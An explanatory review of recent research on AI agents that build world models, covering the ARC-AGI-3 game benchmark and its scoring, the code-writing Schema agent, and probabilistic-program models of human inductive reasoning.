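EMPA was tested on games simpler than Atari games, and Frostbite was not among them. Frostbite is one of 26 games in a standard test that gives an agent about two hours of play on each, as much practice as the professional had in 2015. In 2023 an agent called BBF reached human level on average across the 26 games. On Frostbite it scored about 2,400, a little over half of the professional's score. The improved DQN needed about 200 hours to score nearly as high.

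That meets only the easier part of the challenge. BBF is model-free like the DQN, so it would still need new training for each of the new goals on Lake and colleagues' list.

Tsividis and colleagues point out that EMPA's planner could easily handle such goals, for instance touching every kind of object exactly once, but they left this for future work.

### Games without instructions

Famous Atari games are no longer a good test of whether a system can model something unfamiliar, because current language models were trained on text about all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzle competitions, therefore commissioned 135 new games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what the goal is.

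The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also tested whether two games were too similar. If a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they had to remove or change one of the games. The test was meant to remove shared structure that a library learner could exploit. Within a game there is still plenty to reuse, since later levels combine what the earlier ones teach.

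Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it, the same low threshold as for ARC-AGI-2. The human baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes anyone who got stuck. A score of 100 per cent therefore roughly matches a competent player who finishes, and the average person would score lower.

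An agent's score on a level is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. (There is a cap a little above 1, so that a lucky shortcut can't dominate.) Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighing twice as much as level 1 and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and an agent finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

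(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.11

Under the scoring formula, an agent that clears three levels out of five may still score only 11 per cent. The first results were very low even for such a harsh formula. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on the private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. An agent that cleared only the first level of every five-level game at the human pace would have scored 6.7 per cent.

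### Writing the world model as code

The official test gives a model no tools. Several groups have found that models do far better if they can write their theory of the game as a program and run it. This approach extends EMPA's idea to a much wider range of hypotheses, because a language model can propose any rule it can express in code. TheoryCoder, an earlier agent of this type from 2025, also came from a group that included Tenenbaum and Gershman.

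One of the newest is the subject of Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. (This is a different Zeng from the one who trained networks on arithmetic without zero.) Their agent is unrelated to Schema Networks. It consists of an ordinary language model, whose weights stay fixed, and a set of tools that let it work through this cycle:

1. It observes the grid and tries some actions. The tools record every action and its result.
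2. It writes a program that says which objects are on the screen and what each action does to them. Given the current state and an action, the program predicts the next grid.
3. The tools run the program over the whole history and report every wrong prediction.
4. The model revises the program and repeats the check until it is satisfied.
5. It sets a goal, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test an idea, and searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that gets there. This costs nothing, because the search happens in the program and not in the game.
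6. It carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, the tools cancel the rest of the plan and hand the surprise back to the model.

In one game, LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. The program predicted that the symbol would stay orange after a move, but it turned blue. The agent loses almost nothing by cancelling its plan, and it can tell from the mismatch which rule is missing. The model can add a rule about the tile that changes the symbol's colour, then rerun the history to check that the new rule hasn't broken an old one.

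Zeng and colleagues tested the agent on the 25 public games. With no tools, the same models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent. The table compares the models' scores with Schema to their scores with ordinary coding tools, which let a model keep notes and run code as it likes.

| Language model | Ordinary coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
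| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With Fable 5, the agent finished all 25 games and used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 58.8 when the model had to describe the game in prose instead of code, to 62.3 without the check against history and to 59.2 without the search. It fell furthest, to 52.4, when plans could run on after a wrong prediction, so noticing promptly that the theory is wrong helps at least as much as writing it as code. In one level the agent wrongly believed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign of trouble, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

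The 99.2 per cent doesn't mean that machines have matched people on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard because those games are easier than the private ones and anyone who builds an agent can study them. To illustrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100 per cent by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build tools around three of the games, then tested the tools on the rest. With one set of tools, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Zeng and colleagues themselves report that models trained before the games came out still scored at most 30 per cent in the official set-up in September 2026.

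Two tests of other kinds give better evidence that Schema is general. One is DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules that Tenenbaum and Griffiths helped design. Using GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games, while the same model without it won 11. At maximum effort, the model won 21 with Schema and 19 without it. Schema apparently helps the strongest model less when that model has enough time to think.

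MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to find. Schema collected 33 gems in about 28,000 actions, while the top 50 human players collected a median of 29 and took about 66,000 actions on average. Schema also reused a rule it had worked out early on, that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way. About 25,000 actions later, it met a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-step route that worked exactly as predicted. By then the model's working context had turned over at least 20 times, so the original episode was gone, but the rule was still in the code.

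Researchers disagree about what holds models back on the ARC games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it can't be perception, since models with the right tools can solve some games from the same input. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success depends on perception and not on planning. Schema's results don't settle this, because its program both turns the grid into objects and predicts what they do. But removing its search lowered its score by 14 points, so planning seems to matter at least a little.

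Tenenbaum's group has proposed a broader test. *AI GameStore* (2026) argues for comparing machines with human players who have had the same amount of practice, on games that people design for each other to enjoy. The group used language models, with human help, to make 100 simplified versions of popular games from app stores. In February 2026 the best of seven models scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of these games. Those models are from about the same generation as the ones that scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

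### Words into programs

In all these agents, the language model controls the process and uses the program as a tool. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, calls this arrangement backward. Mice and infants model the world without language, so he thinks that modelling must come first and that language extends it. He proposes an architecture in which the language model only translates a description into a probabilistic program, and Bayesian inference in the program does the reasoning.

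An early version dealt with blocks on a table. People read a description of a scene, such as several tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and a few short stacks at the edge, and judged whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A language model translated the text into code for a physics simulation. Averaged over a few translations and a few runs, the simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the judgements of people who looked at pictures.

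Human scientists built the physics engine for those scenes, but nobody builds one for each situation a person meets. Tenenbaum's colleagues Tyler Brooke-Wilson, Lio Wong and Katie Collins are therefore working on a "model synthesis architecture". The idea is that the mind builds a small model when it needs one, using pieces it remembers and including only what matters for the question at hand, instead of keeping a single huge model of the world.

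Their prototype reads about a series of matches, such as canoe races, and estimates how strong each athlete is. A language model turns the results and the questions into code. It then writes plausible background assumptions in English, such as the idea that stronger athletes may try harder, and turns those into code too. Inference in the finished program gives the answers.

A simple program of this kind, with invented numbers, shows why the inference is worth having. Suppose every athlete has a strength of 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the stronger one wins, with a coin toss for ties. Avery loses to Val. The four combinations of strengths are equally likely beforehand, and this is the probability that Val wins under each:

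| Val | Avery | Val wins, Avery healthy | Val wins, Avery ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If Avery was healthy, the probability that Avery has a strength of 2 falls from 0.5 to (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. If we learn that Avery had a stomach virus, which halves an athlete's strength for the day, the last column applies and the probability is (0.5 + 1) / 3.5, or about 0.43. It falls less because the illness partly explains the defeat. The program needs one extra variable to represent the illness, and the new probability then follows from the rules of probability.

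Wong and colleagues tested the prototype with surprises of this sort that other participants had made up, including Avery's virus. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype's judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words, though he calls the work preliminary.

The prototype is less of an alternative to large language models than the essay suggests. Tenenbaum hopes that a small language model will be enough, because it only has to understand language. But in the canoe example the language model also supplied the idea that strong athletes try harder. Choosing which variables matter is a large part of building a model, and the prototype does this with a network trained on enormous amounts of text, which can't be how people do it.

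### Many hypotheses, a few at a time

In the canoe races, all the results come at once, but evidence often arrives one piece at a time, and learners have to revise their hypotheses. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models this with hypotheses that each pair a short English description with a Python program. Shorter descriptions have a higher prior, and the program determines how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. The model keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, a language model suggests revisions to the pool, and Bayes' rule reweights the results.

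One test uses 250 hidden rules for changing lists of numbers, which people learned from examples. An earlier model searched up to 500,000 programs after each example. The new one considered five suggestions and was much better at predicting which rules people would find hard. This partly answers an old objection to program induction, that no person could search through so many programs.

The small pool also explains mistakes that an ideal reasoner wouldn't make. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is "numbers around 30", and stick to this even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the odd one out. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the examples together, so their order wouldn't matter to a learner who kept every hypothesis in mind. A learner with a small pool may already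 have thrown out "multiples of three" by the time it is needed. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues cut the pool from 70 hypotheses to 20, the model became more likely to stick with its early conclusion, as people do when they have to remember other numbers at the same time.

The model can also choose experiments. In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a secret rule, it picks the arrangement that should best distinguish between its current hypotheses. The model matched people's answers better than a Bayesian model built specifically for the game. More computation eventually made the match worse, as one would expect if people consider only a few possibilities.

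Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided reasoning models because they wanted many plausible guesses, and the additional training those models receive rewards a single right answer. That is sensible for a theory of the mind, but it means that their finding that language models fail on their own at these problems is only weak evidence about the strongest systems now available.

### Teaching a network the answers

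The opposite approach is to run the programs in advance and train a network to give the same answers without running them. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, including Lake and Griffiths, tried this in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). This is amortised inference, which Lake and Tenenbaum suggested in 2016.

A strong language model first wrote almost 15,000 short scenarios about sport, health care and other subjects, in the style of the canoe races. It then wrote a probabilistic program for each. Running the programs gave a probability for every answer from 0 to 100, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of two small language models to reduce

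loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

where p_k is the program's probability for answer k and q_k is the network's. The network therefore has to learn how unsure to be. Training on the average answer alone gave worse results.

After training, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 gave answers much closer to the programs' on new sports scenarios with unfamiliar patterns of wins and losses. Its judgements also agreed more closely with people's, with R² (where 1 is perfect) rising from 0.509 to 0.775, about the same as the 0.769 that the model synthesis prototype had reached with programs. Training on sport alone also improved its answers about health care.

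On outside tests, the models improved mostly in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a general-knowledge test, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.281 to 0.112, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 61.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the scenarios to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model from early 2026, and were surprised that it did worse than Llama 3 had done before this training. They take this as a sign that strong models are poor at uncertain reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because answers were scored against those of a program that a language model wrote. If Gemini made a different but equally sensible assumption about how fatigue affects a team, the resulting difference in its answer counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues report correlations with people for the small models and the programs, but not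 for Gemini.

Some of the programs' answers are also strange. In one printed example, the pickleball players Tariq and Leo win their first match of the day comfortably in calm weather. In their third doubles match, tired and in a strong wind, they lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya. When the question is how likely they are to win a rematch comfortably the next morning in calm weather, the program's answer is 0 out of 100. (The instructions reverse the scale for questions about which team will win, so 0 might mean certain victory, but that would be just as hard to defend.) Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs need better checking.

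A network trained in this way still starts as a language model, with concepts it learned from text. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, wanted a network that finds its own concepts, as an infant must. They trained it only on pairs of observations, from before and after a change. It has a fixed number of symbols, which have no meaning at first, and must explain each change as a sequence of them. Each symbol gets its meaning from how it changes the picture, so one may come to mean "rotate" and another "move left".

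The network prefers short explanations. After each step k it measures how far its picture still is from the target, and it chooses the step with the lowest value of

λᵏ × error

where λ is a number above 1. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the errors after one, two and three steps are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.09. The products are 0.60, 0.144 and 0.156, so the network stops at two steps, because the third improves the picture too little to be worth a symbol. Without this pressure, it could explain every change with a long string of tiny operations that would be no use anywhere else.

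To test whether the network has found a real rule, Baek and colleagues apply the sequence it inferred from one pair to a different starting picture. They report that this works for new combinations of operations and for sequences longer than any in training, where MLC failed. The network had help from an earlier training run, which taught it to encode and decode pictures. The method also relies on the assumption that a symbol always has the same effect, which made both Schema Networks and EMPA quick to learn but hard to use in a world with any randomness.
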